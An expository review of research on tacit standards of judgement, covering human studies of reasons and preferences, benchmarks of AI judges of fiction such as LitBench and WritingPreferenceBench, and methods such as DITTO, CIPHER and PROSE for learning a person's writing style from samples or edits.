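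Both sides may be partly right. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a single neural network that learns in two ways, from examples in its current input and through lasting changes to its weights. These have different properties and compete to control the network's behaviour, and they can produce the kind of double dissociation that researchers have taken as a sign of separate systems.

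For teaching, whether people can learn what they cannot describe matters more than how many learning systems they have, and the critics' own data help answer that question. At the end of the experiment with 80 people, Edmunds and colleagues asked everyone to describe their strategy in words or pictures. Among those who described one, 44.8% in the rule-based group gave the correct rule and nobody in the information-integration group did, although the two groups had sorted the lines with similar accuracy.

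Those descriptions may also have been inaccurate. Some people's answers best fitted a diagonal boundary, which is a sign of combining the two features, but everyone in this group who described a strategy reported an ordinary rule, such as "long lines are A". They may really have followed such a rule and been misclassified by the statistical model. Edmunds and colleagues think this is quite likely, because the diagonal boundary fitted their answers only slightly better than the alternatives. Or they may have sorted one way and described another when asked. An editor's list of reasons could be wrong in the same way, even if the editor didn't intend to mislead anyone.

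### Reasons that change the judgement

If people name reasons that did not produce their judgement, thinking about reasons might also shift the judgement towards the ones they named. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked for a consumer magazine. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. The ratings of students who did not analyse their reasons correlated with the trained tasters' ranking at about 0.55 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, compared with about 0.11 for students who did.

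The same paper reports a larger study, in which 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than students who did neither, but Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. They argue that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, which they then used to choose. Evaluating every attribute made the courses seem more alike, because nearly every course has some good points and some bad ones. Scoring against a rubric is much like this second exercise. A judge who marks each story for plot, voice, pace and originality may produce totals too close together to reflect a preference the judge felt clearly at first.

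The students who gave reasons judged worse only if the experts' ranking of the jams is the right standard. A student who prefers the jam that placed 44th has not made a mistake, at least if the preference lasts. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoided this problem by measuring people's own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home from a selection of art reproductions and humorous pictures. Those who had first thought about their reasons were more likely to pick a humorous one. Three weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than students who had simply chosen.

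The researchers argue that people who think about their reasons notice whatever is easy to put into words. It is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting of water lilies is pleasant to live with, so people who give reasons choose the joke, but their original feeling returns over the next few weeks. This fits the problem of standards that people cannot state, because the harm comes from the gap between what people respond to and what they can describe. Wilson and colleagues expect attitudes to change when a contrary reason happens to come to mind, so giving reasons should do little damage where the features that are easy to name are also the ones that matter.

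The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, since nobody observed which features determined people's original preferences, and the jam study was small by current standards. Read cautiously, it suggests that asking for reasons can alter the preference a researcher wants to record. Anyone who collects ranked examples can easily reduce this risk by asking for the choice first and the reasons afterwards. The same problem may arise with language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, although giving reasons may not affect a model as it affects a person.

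Describing something can interfere with memory as well as with liking. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a short video of a bank robbery. Some of them then spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had written the description were later about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. The researchers named this effect "verbal overshadowing". One explanation is that a person who has written "thin nose, dark hair" later looks for a face that fits those words and relies less on the more detailed visual memory.

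Later studies found smaller effects. In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published a registered replication, in which many laboratories follow a plan fixed in advance and report the outcome whatever it is. In one version of the experiment, people who described the robber immediately after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who had listed American states and capitals. In the other, people described him 20 minutes later, and the difference was 16 points.

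The effect is therefore real but smaller than the original figure, and it depends heavily on when people describe the face. Immediate descriptions didn't do serious harm, which suggests that words don't always crowd out a visual memory. A fresh memory may be harder to disrupt, or an immediate description may contain fewer guesses; the replication doesn't settle which. The experiment also tested memory for only one face. Describing a face may blur the memory of it without harming a person's general ability to recognise faces, and a standard of judgement is more like that general ability.

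### Experts who cannot explain and sentences that work

An expert's inability to explain a skill does not show that words cannot convey it. In chick sexing, a brief instruction brought novices up to experts' level on photographs. The novices learned where to look and what shape to look for, which was roughly whether a small structure bulges or lies flat.

In the terms used for the striped discs, this is a rule-based category with a single feature. It is hard to learn because the learner must find that feature among many irrelevant folds and bumps, and must handle the bird quickly enough to see it. A learner who is told only "male" or "female" after each chick may need thousands of birds to work out which bump matters. An expert who learned this way may be unable to explain the cue because they learned it without ever putting it into words, just as a fluent speaker may never have stated a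 rule of grammar.

In the experiment with striped discs, by contrast, the experimenters had written the rule themselves and could state it exactly, but the students who received it gained nothing. So whether someone can explain a standard is a poor guide to whether an explanation would help a learner. The way to find out is to give the best available description to people who lack the skill and compare them with people who learn without the description, as both studies did.

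A description may also convey only part of a skill. *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* notes that people typically learn concepts better from feedback with an explanation than from the right answer alone, though the explanation also gives them more to process. Rosedahl and colleagues suggest teaching in words whatever part of an expert's judgement has a usable rule, and leaving the rest to practice with feedback. They cite a course on recognising diseased tissue that used no explicit instruction and gave better results than traditional training. They attribute this to the skill being mostly of a kind that words cannot help with, but they have not yet tested that explanation.

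### Weights people state and weights their choices imply

Many judgements combine features that everybody can name, such as the test scores a doctor reads or the salary, location and hours a graduate compares when choosing between jobs. But people may be unable to say how much weight they give each feature. Researchers can ask them directly, or collect their judgements and work out which weights would best reproduce those judgements.

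In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) took the second approach with 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged whether each of 861 psychiatric patients was psychotic or neurotic from 11 questionnaire scores per patient. For each clinician, Goldberg used regression to find the weighted sum of the scores that best matched the clinician's judgements. He did not use the patients' true diagnoses to fit these formulas, yet most of them predicted the diagnoses better than the clinician they were modelled on. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated with the true diagnoses at 0.28 and the formulas at 0.31.

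A formula fitted to a person's judgements can predict more accurately than that person because it is consistent. A clinician who sees the same scores twice may rate the patient 7 out of 11 on Monday and 5 on Friday because of tiredness or the previous patient, while the formula gives the same answer each time. It keeps whatever is systematic in the clinician's judgements and drops the rest, so its predictions are better than the clinician's if most of what it drops is error. A reward model trained on one person's comparisons could have the same advantage.

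A later analysis gives reason to doubt that the formulas had extracted the clinicians' tacit knowledge. In 1974, Dawes and Corrigan applied other weights to the same scores, making sure only that each score counted in the right direction.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The clinicians | 0.28 |
| Formulas fitted to the clinicians' judgements | 0.31 |
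| Random weights | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 |
| Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Weights chosen at random did almost as well as the clinicians' own, and equal weights did better. The formulas' advantage therefore came mainly from applying some sensible set of weights consistently, and it is little evidence of whether the clinicians used those weights themselves. The last row also shows that the scores contained a good deal of information the clinicians had failed to use.

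The comparison also depends on a standard outside the judge. The diagnosis can show that a clinician's departure from the formula was a mistake, but there may be nothing to check an editor's taste against except the editor's own choices. When the editor departs from the usual pattern and passes over a well-made story for a strange one, that may be a lapse or an especially careful choice, and a formula that smooths out inconsistency will treat both alike.

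Market researchers have compared stated and inferred weights more directly. In conjoint analysis, people rank or rate descriptions of whole products, and the researcher infers how much each attribute contributed to their judgements. In the self-explicated approach, people rate the possible values of each attribute and say how important the attribute is to them. A product's score is the sum of the ratings of its attribute values, each multiplied by the importance of that attribute.

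Suppose a graduate says that salary deserves 60 points out of 100 and location 40. An offer with the better salary in the worse city scores 60, and one with the worse salary in the better city scores 40. If the graduate still ranks the offer in the better city higher, the ranking implies that location has more than half of the weight. Conjoint analysis infers the weights from such rankings, on the view that people are better at choosing than at reporting how they choose. The earlier evidence about reasons and posters suggests that this method should easily outperform asking people for their weights.

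Srinivasan and Park found otherwise in *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement* (1997), a study of MBA students' job preferences. The students first stated how much weight they gave each attribute in a full list, then judged whole job profiles built from the attributes that mattered most to each of them. Srinivasan and Park designed a method that combined both sources, and expected it to predict better than the stated weights alone. Instead, the stated weights alone predicted slightly better, although the difference was not statistically significant.

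One likely reason is the number of things a person has to weigh. Six attributes with three possible values each make 729 possible jobs. That is too many to rank, so a researcher might ask someone to rank 18 and use the ranking to estimate 12 quantities (two differences for each attribute). The person also has to keep all six attributes in mind while ranking, and people often cope by looking at only two or three. Asking about one attribute at a time avoids this. The weights people state may be somewhat wrong, but as with the clinicians, a sum of sensible attributes can still predict well.

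The students were also well placed to describe what they wanted. Salary, location and hours have ordinary names, and someone looking for a job has probably discussed them with friends and family for months. The students therefore had every advantage of the chat teachers who could see the features. The result is a strong reason not to assume that choices always reveal more than words do.

The finding does not extend to standards that people have no words for, because the researcher had to list the attributes before either method could begin. The job profiles consisted only of those attributes, so a student ranking them could not respond to anything else, whereas an editor who ranks two whole stories can respond to qualities that nobody has listed.

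## Judging fiction with and without written reasoning

Researchers often ask a language model to write out its reasons before it judges a story. People sometimes judge worse when they analyse their reasons, and results from two benchmarks seem to conflict on whether models do too. On LitBench, a collection of stories from Reddit, written reasoning lowered a trained judge's agreement with readers from about 78% to 72%. On WritingPreferenceBench, a collection of model-written texts, the best reward model that reasons in words reached 81.8% accuracy, while reward models that only produce a score averaged 52.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

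A judge comparing two stories can write out its reasoning about that pair before choosing, or it can apply criteria that somebody fixed before it saw either story. An editor who says "I took the second because the first explains its own ending" is reasoning at the moment of judgement, but the same objection becomes a fixed criterion if the editor tells an assistant beforehand to reject such stories. The two headline results are about reasoning at the moment of judgement and provide little evidence about criteria fixed in advance.

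### Votes from Reddit readers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people answer prompts with short stories and readers vote for the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and counts the one with more votes as preferred. Votes also depend on things other than the writing. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. The preferred story was still the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until it was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one.

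This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Cleaning the data mattered more than the number of pairs. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the correction for posting time levelled off at about 65% on the test, and one trained on 1.03 million pairs without the correction for length levelled off at 70%.

The researchers trained three kinds of judge on the cleaned pairs and compared them with language models that had no such training.

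| Judge | What it produces | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scalar reward model | A score for each story | 78% |
| Trained generative reward model | The letter A or B | 78% |
| Trained generative reward model with reasoning | Reasons, then A or B | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | Reasons, then A or B | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | Reasons, then A or B | 70% |

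The scalar model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, while a generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict. The two generative judges learned from the same votes, so comparing them is a fairly close test of written reasoning. Their one other difference was that the third judge learned to imitate reasons GPT-4.1 wrote, because Reddit readers don't explain their votes.

GPT-4.1 agrees with readers only 70% of the time, and the judge that imitated it ended up close to that level. If GPT-4.1 wrote its reasons without being shown the readers' choice, about three in ten probably supported the story readers didn't choose. If it was shown their choice, it was justifying a decision readers had made for their own reasons. Either way, the result shows the harm from learning another model's reasons, which may differ from the harm from reasoning itself.

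Writing out reasoning may also reduce accuracy less in larger models. The reasoning judge improved steadily with size, up to 74%, while the judge that wrote only a letter did about as well at 1 billion parameters as at 7 or 8 billion. Across the untrained judges, verdicts were noticeably more accurate when the explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had little connection with accuracy.

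### Scores from trained annotators

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to test taste separately from the ability to spot mistakes. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, including fairy tales and poems but also product manuals and marketing emails. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for serious errors of grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt.

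After eight hours of training on a written rubric, eleven annotators then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant creative and publishable, a 2 competent but predictable, and a 1 formulaic. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

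The researchers tested seven existing reward models without training them on any of these pairs.

| Reward model | Reasons first? | English, all genres | English, fiction | Chinese, all genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 62.9% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 33.9% | 51.2% |
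| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 89.6% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that modelling subjective preferences may require reasoning in words. The table supports this much less clearly than the headline figures do, because the 81.8% comes from one model. Another 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, which also writes out its reasoning, scored 25 points lower. On English fiction, one scalar model outscored two of the three reasoning models. Something other than written reasoning must therefore explain most of the best model's lead.

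The scalar average is also doubtful. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor results on stories are weak evidence about scalar models in general. AceMath's English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma to the first decimal place in seven of eight genres, which is very unlikely for two unrelated models and suggests a copying error.

### What could produce the reversal

The benchmarks differ most in whether the judges had seen examples of the taste they had to match. Fein and colleagues' scalar model learned from tens of thousands of votes by the same community that it was tested on, whereas the scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench had learned from other people's preferences about other things. The 78% and 52.7% results are therefore compatible, because a scalar model can learn a taste from unexplained examples but can't be expected to match one it wasn't trained on.

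The labels also differ because Reddit readers voted without instructions, while the annotators had learned a rubric. Ying and colleagues, who collected the annotators' scores, also asked 14 language models to choose the better text for its creativity, style and emotional resonance. The models averaged 53.9%. Those built for extended reasoning did no better than the others (r = 0.08), although a judge that reasons in words should have a better chance of reproducing scores that partly reflect a stated criterion. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% on the English pairs, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which is not one, scored 68.7%.

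Removing errors probably explains less. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their own pairs and found that bad grammar and incoherence generally weren't why stories lost. The losing stories more often seemed dry, confusing or crowded with characters. Length may matter more, because WritingPreferenceBench controls it only loosely. Its preferred English texts average 1,450 words and its rejected ones 840, though the medians are closer (962 and 792). A judge biased towards longer texts would benefit from this difference, but would have no such advantage on LitBench.

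Later tests of one family of models make the reversal look smaller still. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested existing reward models on LitBench. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from the RM-R1 family scored 65.1%, close to the 62.5% that a model of the same size and family scored on the English half of WritingPreferenceBench. An older scalar model, UltraRM-13B, scored 69.8% on LitBench. The comparison did not include the 7-billion-parameter model that scored 81.8%, so it doesn't show whether that model's lead would hold on LitBench.

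### The same judge with reasoning on and off

A cleaner test is to switch reasoning on and off in one model while changing nothing else. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, using Qwen3-32B on 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Without rubrics, the model scored 61.6% with reasoning off and 63.9% with it on. With so few pairs, a difference of about two points could easily be due to chance.

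Their results also suggest that position bias is another reason prompted judges do so badly on this benchmark. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the texts reversed, and some judges often chose the same position both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself this way on 62% of pairs. Such a pair counts as half right, since one of the two verdicts must match the annotators. The model's overall score was 58.4%, so it must have agreed with the annotators on about 72% of the pairs where it was consistent. A judge can therefore score near 50% overall and still agree with the annotators fairly often when it is consistent. Qwen3-32B contradicted itself on 16% of pairs without reasoning and 21% with it.

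*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) made the same comparison with pictures. Three models rated the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches, once with reasoning and once without. Reasoning changed the correlation with human ratings by between −0.075 and +0.012. Two of the models hardly changed, and the third did slightly worse with reasoning on both sets. None of the models was trained on the human ratings, so the study did not test how reasoning affects a judge that has learned a particular taste.

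The reasoning was still closely connected to the ratings. Orwig and Beaty removed all digits from the text and had another model guess the ratings from it without seeing the pictures. The guesses correlated with the original ratings at 0.82. A model's ratings were lower relative to people's when it wrote more about originality, and higher when it wrote more about visual quality. This makes the text useful for finding where a model's judgments differ from human taste. It doesn't show that the text caused the ratings, since a model could settle on a number early and write reasons to fit.

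### Training a judge to give better reasons

If imitated reasons were the problem on LitBench, better reasons might help. The usual alternative to imitation is to let a model write its own reasoning and reward it when its verdict is right. But Li and colleagues point out that with only two possible verdicts, a judge with poor reasons is still right about half the time, and training then reinforces those reasons.

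Their solution adds a second reward for the content of the reasoning. One model, trained on human critiques, lists the points a good critique of each pair should cover. Another checks whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly, leaves it out or gets it wrong. A critique with m points correct, u missing and e wrong scores 2m/(2m + u + 2e), so three correct, one missing and one wrong gives 6/9, or 0.67. The judge receives this reward only if its verdict is correct. The table shows how judges trained in different ways performed on LitBench.

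| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Reward for correct verdicts and well-founded critiques | 65.7% | 69.6% |

As in Fein and colleagues' experiment, imitating reasons made the judges worse, even though people had written the reasons this time. However, the critiques came from a general collection of feedback on assistants' answers, and the judges that imitated them were not trained on any LitBench pairs. The last two rows are easier to compare because both kinds of judge were trained on the same 60,000 pairs, some of them from LitBench. Rewarding the content of the critique added a modest two to three points. Direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains directly on preferences, came within 0.3 points of that result on the larger model.

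None of these judges came near the 78% that Fein and colleagues reached without written reasoning. But Fein and colleagues trained only on Reddit stories, while Li and colleagues' training pairs also covered code, mathematics and safety, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning.

### Criteria fixed before the judge reads

Chen and colleagues also gave each judge a rubric with criteria fixed in advance. On the pairs from WritingPreferenceBench, the rubric improved the accuracy of only one of the eight judges, GPT-5.2, which rose from 52.7% to 57.2%. The accuracy of the other seven stayed the same or fell by less than 1.5 points. Rubrics helped much more with judging research reports, where they raised average accuracy on one data set from 55% to 71%. Rubrics evidently help more when the qualities that matter are easier to name.

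In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test a judge that receives new criteria for every prompt. They report that it scores 80.7% on LitBench, the highest of any judge discussed here. One model reads the prompt, but not the stories, and writes five criteria with a scoring scale for each. For a wedding blessing, these included emotional resonance, conciseness and suitability for the occasion. For fiction, the model's instructions recommend qualities such as a sound plot, consistent characters and good pacing. The judge then reads the criteria and both stories, and outputs only the winner.

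This judge writes no reasoning, so its 80.7% is not evidence that reasoning at the moment of judgement helps. It is also weak evidence that the criteria help, because Wei and colleagues report no version trained without them. Training on LitBench's 43,000 pairs raised the same 8-billion-parameter model from 68.8% to 80.7%, and a 1.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 77.6%. The judge's lead of about three points over Fein and colleagues' judges could come from the criteria, a newer base model or the 6,000 extra examples of short greetings in its training data. The judge could even have learned to ignore the criteria, since training depends only on naming the right winner.

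The score probably measures agreement with readers, although Wei and colleagues describe it as agreement with proprietary AI judges. The figures they list for Claude and GPT-4.1 are identical to Fein and colleagues' figures for agreement with readers.

In the conference version of their paper, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) looked for criteria in the votes. A small neural network found 32 recurring differences between preferred and rejected stories, and a language model described them in words. Readers tended to favour a protagonist's detailed self-reflection and dark or ironic humour, and to dislike long passages of world-building. A weighted sum of the 32 features predicted 61.2% of choices, well below the 78% predicted by judges trained on whole stories. The network was small, so a longer list of features might do better. But the sum used the network's measurements of each feature,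 and someone using only the written descriptions might do worse.

### Readers outside the training data

A judge that learns from examples is also limited to the taste of the people who supplied them. Fein and colleagues tested their best judge on five other collections of writing preferences, mostly about edited or model-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. They also had it rank 64 new model-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed crowdworkers the highest- and lowest-ranked stories. The crowdworkers preferred the highest-ranked story only 56% of the time, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

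Sometimes readers share almost no taste that an AI system could learn. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people read 60 pairs of stories, each pair written by two models from the same prompt. The readers' agreement was close to chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but individual readers were fairly consistent with themselves, which suggests that they applied different standards. A group of LLM judges, selected because their scores had matched human ratings on earlier data, favoured the same side in 59 of the 60 pairs. The judges' scores correlated with surface features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary.

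LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench contain few pairs of this kind by design. LitBench requires a clear difference in votes and WritingPreferenceBench requires annotators to agree, so both mostly test judges on choices where readers lean the same way.

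## Learning one person's writing style from a few samples

The most accurate judges of Reddit stories learned from tens of thousands of votes. Someone who wants a model to write emails in their style can't supply that much data, but they probably have a few of their own emails to use as demonstrations. Researchers have mostly either trained or prompted a model with such samples directly, or had a language model infer a description of the person's style and write from that. Inferring a description from a few emails is harder than inferring a rubric from a whole population's choices, because many descriptions fit the same few emails.

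### Turning a few samples into many comparisons

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced a method called DITTO that needs fewer than ten samples. It assumes that whatever the person wrote is better than whatever the model writes for the same task. The model can produce any number of inferior versions, so a handful of emails yields a large set of ranked pairs. DITTO works as follows:

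1. The researchers briefly train a model to imitate the person's samples.
2. For each task that the samples cover, the model writes several texts of its own.
3. The researchers assume a ranking, with the person's samples at the top, the current model's texts below them, and the texts of each earlier version of the model lower still.
4. They train the model on pairs from this ranking, then go back to step 2 with the improved model.

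With seven samples and ten model texts for each, every round adds 70 pairs of a sample and a new model text. Pairs of this kind make up 70% of the training data. Another 20% pair a sample with an older model text, and the remaining 10% pair texts from two versions of the model.

The person's own samples rank highest because the goal is to write like that person. Ranking later versions of the model above earlier ones is only an assumption, though Shaikh and colleagues found that the model did tend to improve from round to round. When they left out pairs comparing texts from two model versions, DITTO's win rate in a test judged by GPT-4 fell only from 70.1% to 68.1%. It fell to 57.3% when the model generated all its texts at the start, presumably because its faults change during training and the old texts no longer reflect them.

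The training in step 4 uses direct preference optimisation, which applies the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model. A text's score is the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since step 1, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the person's email and halved that of the model's version, the scores are 0.69 and −0.69, and the formula gives the person's email a 0.8 chance of being better. Further training pushes this chance towards 1. Ordinary fine-tuning only makes the person's phrasing more likely, while DITTO also makes the model's habitual phrasing less likely. On writing by 20 authors, with GPT-4 as the judge, DITTO's win rate was about 11 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning's on the same samples.

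### Samples against prompts that users wrote themselves

Shaikh and colleagues also tested DITTO with 16 people, using models that are now several generations old. Each person chose four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback, and supplied two sample emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and those who did often changed nearly half of it. Each person also wrote and refined a prompt for GPT-4. Finally, they compared emails that five methods had produced for the other two tasks.

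| Method | Model | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO with four samples | Mistral 7B | 72.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the four samples | Mistral 7B | 60.1% |
| The four samples in the prompt | GPT-4 | 48.1% |
| The user's own prompt | GPT-4 | 44.2% |
| The task alone | GPT-4 | 25.0% |

DITTO's lead was 27.9 points over the users' own prompts and about 24 points over putting samples in the prompt. A revised version of the paper gives these leads as 21.9 and 17.2 points in its results table but keeps the old figures in its introduction. The revised figures are probably sounder, because 16 people making 20 choices each would give 128 comparisons per method. The revised percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 128, while most of the earlier ones don't.

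Both pairs of figures compare DITTO, which changes the model's weights, with prompting, so they don't isolate the advantage of examples over words. A fairer comparison is between the two GPT-4 methods that used information about the user, since the same model received either the samples or the user's own description. The samples did better by 3.9 points in the original figures and 4.7 in the revised ones, which could easily be chance with so few comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into prompts. But four of a user's own emails helped GPT-4 hardly more than the user's description did, so part of the problem was that GPT-4 used both poorly. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that its emails still sounded like GPT-4 even with the samples in the prompt.

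*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that people misdescribe what they want. Fifty people made 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with a draft. Their choices depended most on how much effort the text took to compose and not at all on urgency, yet they ranked urgency first when asked what mattered. Predictions based on their stated preferences were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions based on their behaviour. That difference is small, and the study is about when to offer help, not how to write. Still, "effort" and "urgency" are ordinary words, so the participants' mistake did not come from a lack of vocabulary. The MBA students who stated how much salary and location mattered to them did better, perhaps because they had thought about jobs for months.

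### Four emails or 500 choices

A person could also teach a style by choosing between emails that the model writes. As a preliminary test, one of DITTO's creators supplied four sample emails and made 500 choices between pairs of emails by Mistral 7B. Training on the 500 choices did not bring the model close to what DITTO achieved with the four samples. When the pairs came from a version of Mistral that had already trained on the samples, the model still needed more than 500 choices to match DITTO's results.

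Shaikh and colleagues describe demonstrations as an order of magnitude more efficient than choices, which means they need about a tenth as much data. In this test, the ratio of choices to written emails was more than 125 to 1, but writing an email takes much longer than making a choice. The test also involved only one person, and each comparison of methods used only 20 pairs of emails.

The difference is probably because both emails in a pair sounded like Mistral. A person who picks the less generic of two generic emails reveals little about how they write, while an email they wrote themselves shows hundreds of their decisions about words, order and tone. DITTO also trains on comparisons, but the better item in most of its pairs is the person's own writing. So ranked examples can teach very little when none of the candidates are close to what the person wants, even if the person ranks them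 perfectly.

Additional samples brought diminishing gains. On emails and blog posts by ten of the 20 authors, going from one sample to three improved DITTO's relative performance by 11.9%, and going from one to seven improved it by 15.4%. Training on seven samples took 15 minutes, compared with two for ordinary fine-tuning, and some of the trained models refused to write computer programs, which they could do before training. A user also cannot find out what the model has learned about them by inspecting its weights.

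Later work has tried to get similar benefits without changing the model's weights, since most users of commercial models cannot change them. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) moves DITTO's cycle of attempts and corrections into the prompt. The model writes an attempt, compares it with the user's real text and explains the differences. The next prompt includes the failed attempt and the explanation along with the sample. The model therefore gets a ranked pair and a reason for the ranking, although it wrote the reason itself.

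### Inferring a description from edits

If a system infers a description of a user's style, the user can read and correct it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a method that learns from the changes people make to a model's draft before they use it, so it requires no extra effort from them. After each substantial edit, GPT-4 writes a short explanation of the change, such as "bullet points, brief", and CIPHER stores it with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, CIPHER merges the explanations from the most similar earlier documents into one description, which GPT-4 uses to write the draft.

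Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on a benchmark called PRELUDE, in which GPT-4 also plays the user. The simulated user follows written preferences that are hidden from the assistant and vary by document type, such as bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The table shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 documents.

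| What the assistant had | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Five earlier edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER's description | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The user's true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

On this benchmark the inferred description did better than the examples, and for emails the examples did not help at all. Seven people also compared summaries, and they preferred CIPHER's to those written from examples in 11 of 15 cases. However, drafts written from the user's true preferences needed far fewer edits than drafts written from CIPHER's description, so the description missed a lot or got a lot wrong.

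A person's edits to an assistant's draft may be poor samples of their style. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated user who wants a summary about hot dogs for young children. The assistant wrongly writes it as questions and answers. The user simplifies the words but keeps the format, although they write ordinary paragraphs when starting from scratch. An assistant that learns from this edit could conclude that the user likes questions and answers.

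Real people's edits have the same problem. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited model-written drafts for tasks where their personal style mattered to them. Editing brought the drafts closer to the participants' unaided writing, but the results were still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. Many participants still felt that the edited text represented them, so asking people whether a text sounds like them would not reveal the problem.

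### Refining and checking the description

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues designed PROSE, a method that learns a user's preferences from texts the user writes independently. It starts with a description of those preferences based on any earlier samples, and writes its own version of the user's latest text. A language model compares the two versions and revises the description to reduce the differences. PROSE then writes again from the revised description, and repeats this up to five times. Finally, it splits the description into separate preferences, checks each against the user's earlier texts, and drops those without enough support.

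The check removed preferences that came from a single article, such as mentioning geography early. It also removed "use rhetorical questions sparingly" for a user who wanted rhetorical questions, because that user used them freely. One wrong qualifier can make a description fail such a check, which then discards the correct part too.

To test PROSE, the researchers built a benchmark called PLUME. GPT-4o plays nine users, each with four written preferences, such as "use archaic language" or "be sharply critical". Each user provides five texts during the test. GPT-4o also judges how well the assistant's texts follow each preference, on a scale from −2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it). The scores below are averages over four language models that served as the assistant. The last column rescales them so that an assistant given no information about the user scores 0% and one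 given the true preferences scores 100%.

| What the assistant had | Mean score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.00 | 0% |
| CIPHER's description | 0.14 | 40% |
| PROSE's description | 1.07 | 73% |
| The user's texts in the prompt | 1.37 | 84% |
| PROSE's description and the user's texts | 1.49 | 88% |
| The user's true preferences | 1.83 | 100% |

Much of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from better instructions to the model. Without repeated refinement or the final check, PROSE works on the same principle as CIPHER, yet it still scored 0.74. Repeated refinement accounted for most of the remaining lead, and the final check added only 0.05.

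### Where the loss occurs

The assistant did better with the examples than with the inferred descriptions, and better still with the true description. A written description could therefore have given the assistant everything the examples did and more. The assistant had little trouble following a correct description, so the loss came from inferring the wrong one. GPT-4o rated the similarity between PROSE's descriptions and the true preferences at only 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 4.

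This result depends on how the benchmark works. GPT-4o simulates each PLUME user by following four written phrases, then scores the assistant against the same phrases. Every criterion is therefore already in words that GPT-4o can use, and any quality of the texts that the phrases leave out doesn't affect the score. For a real writer, there may be no equivalent of the true description. The magazine editor sincerely tried to provide one by listing reasons, but the list barely helped the assistant.

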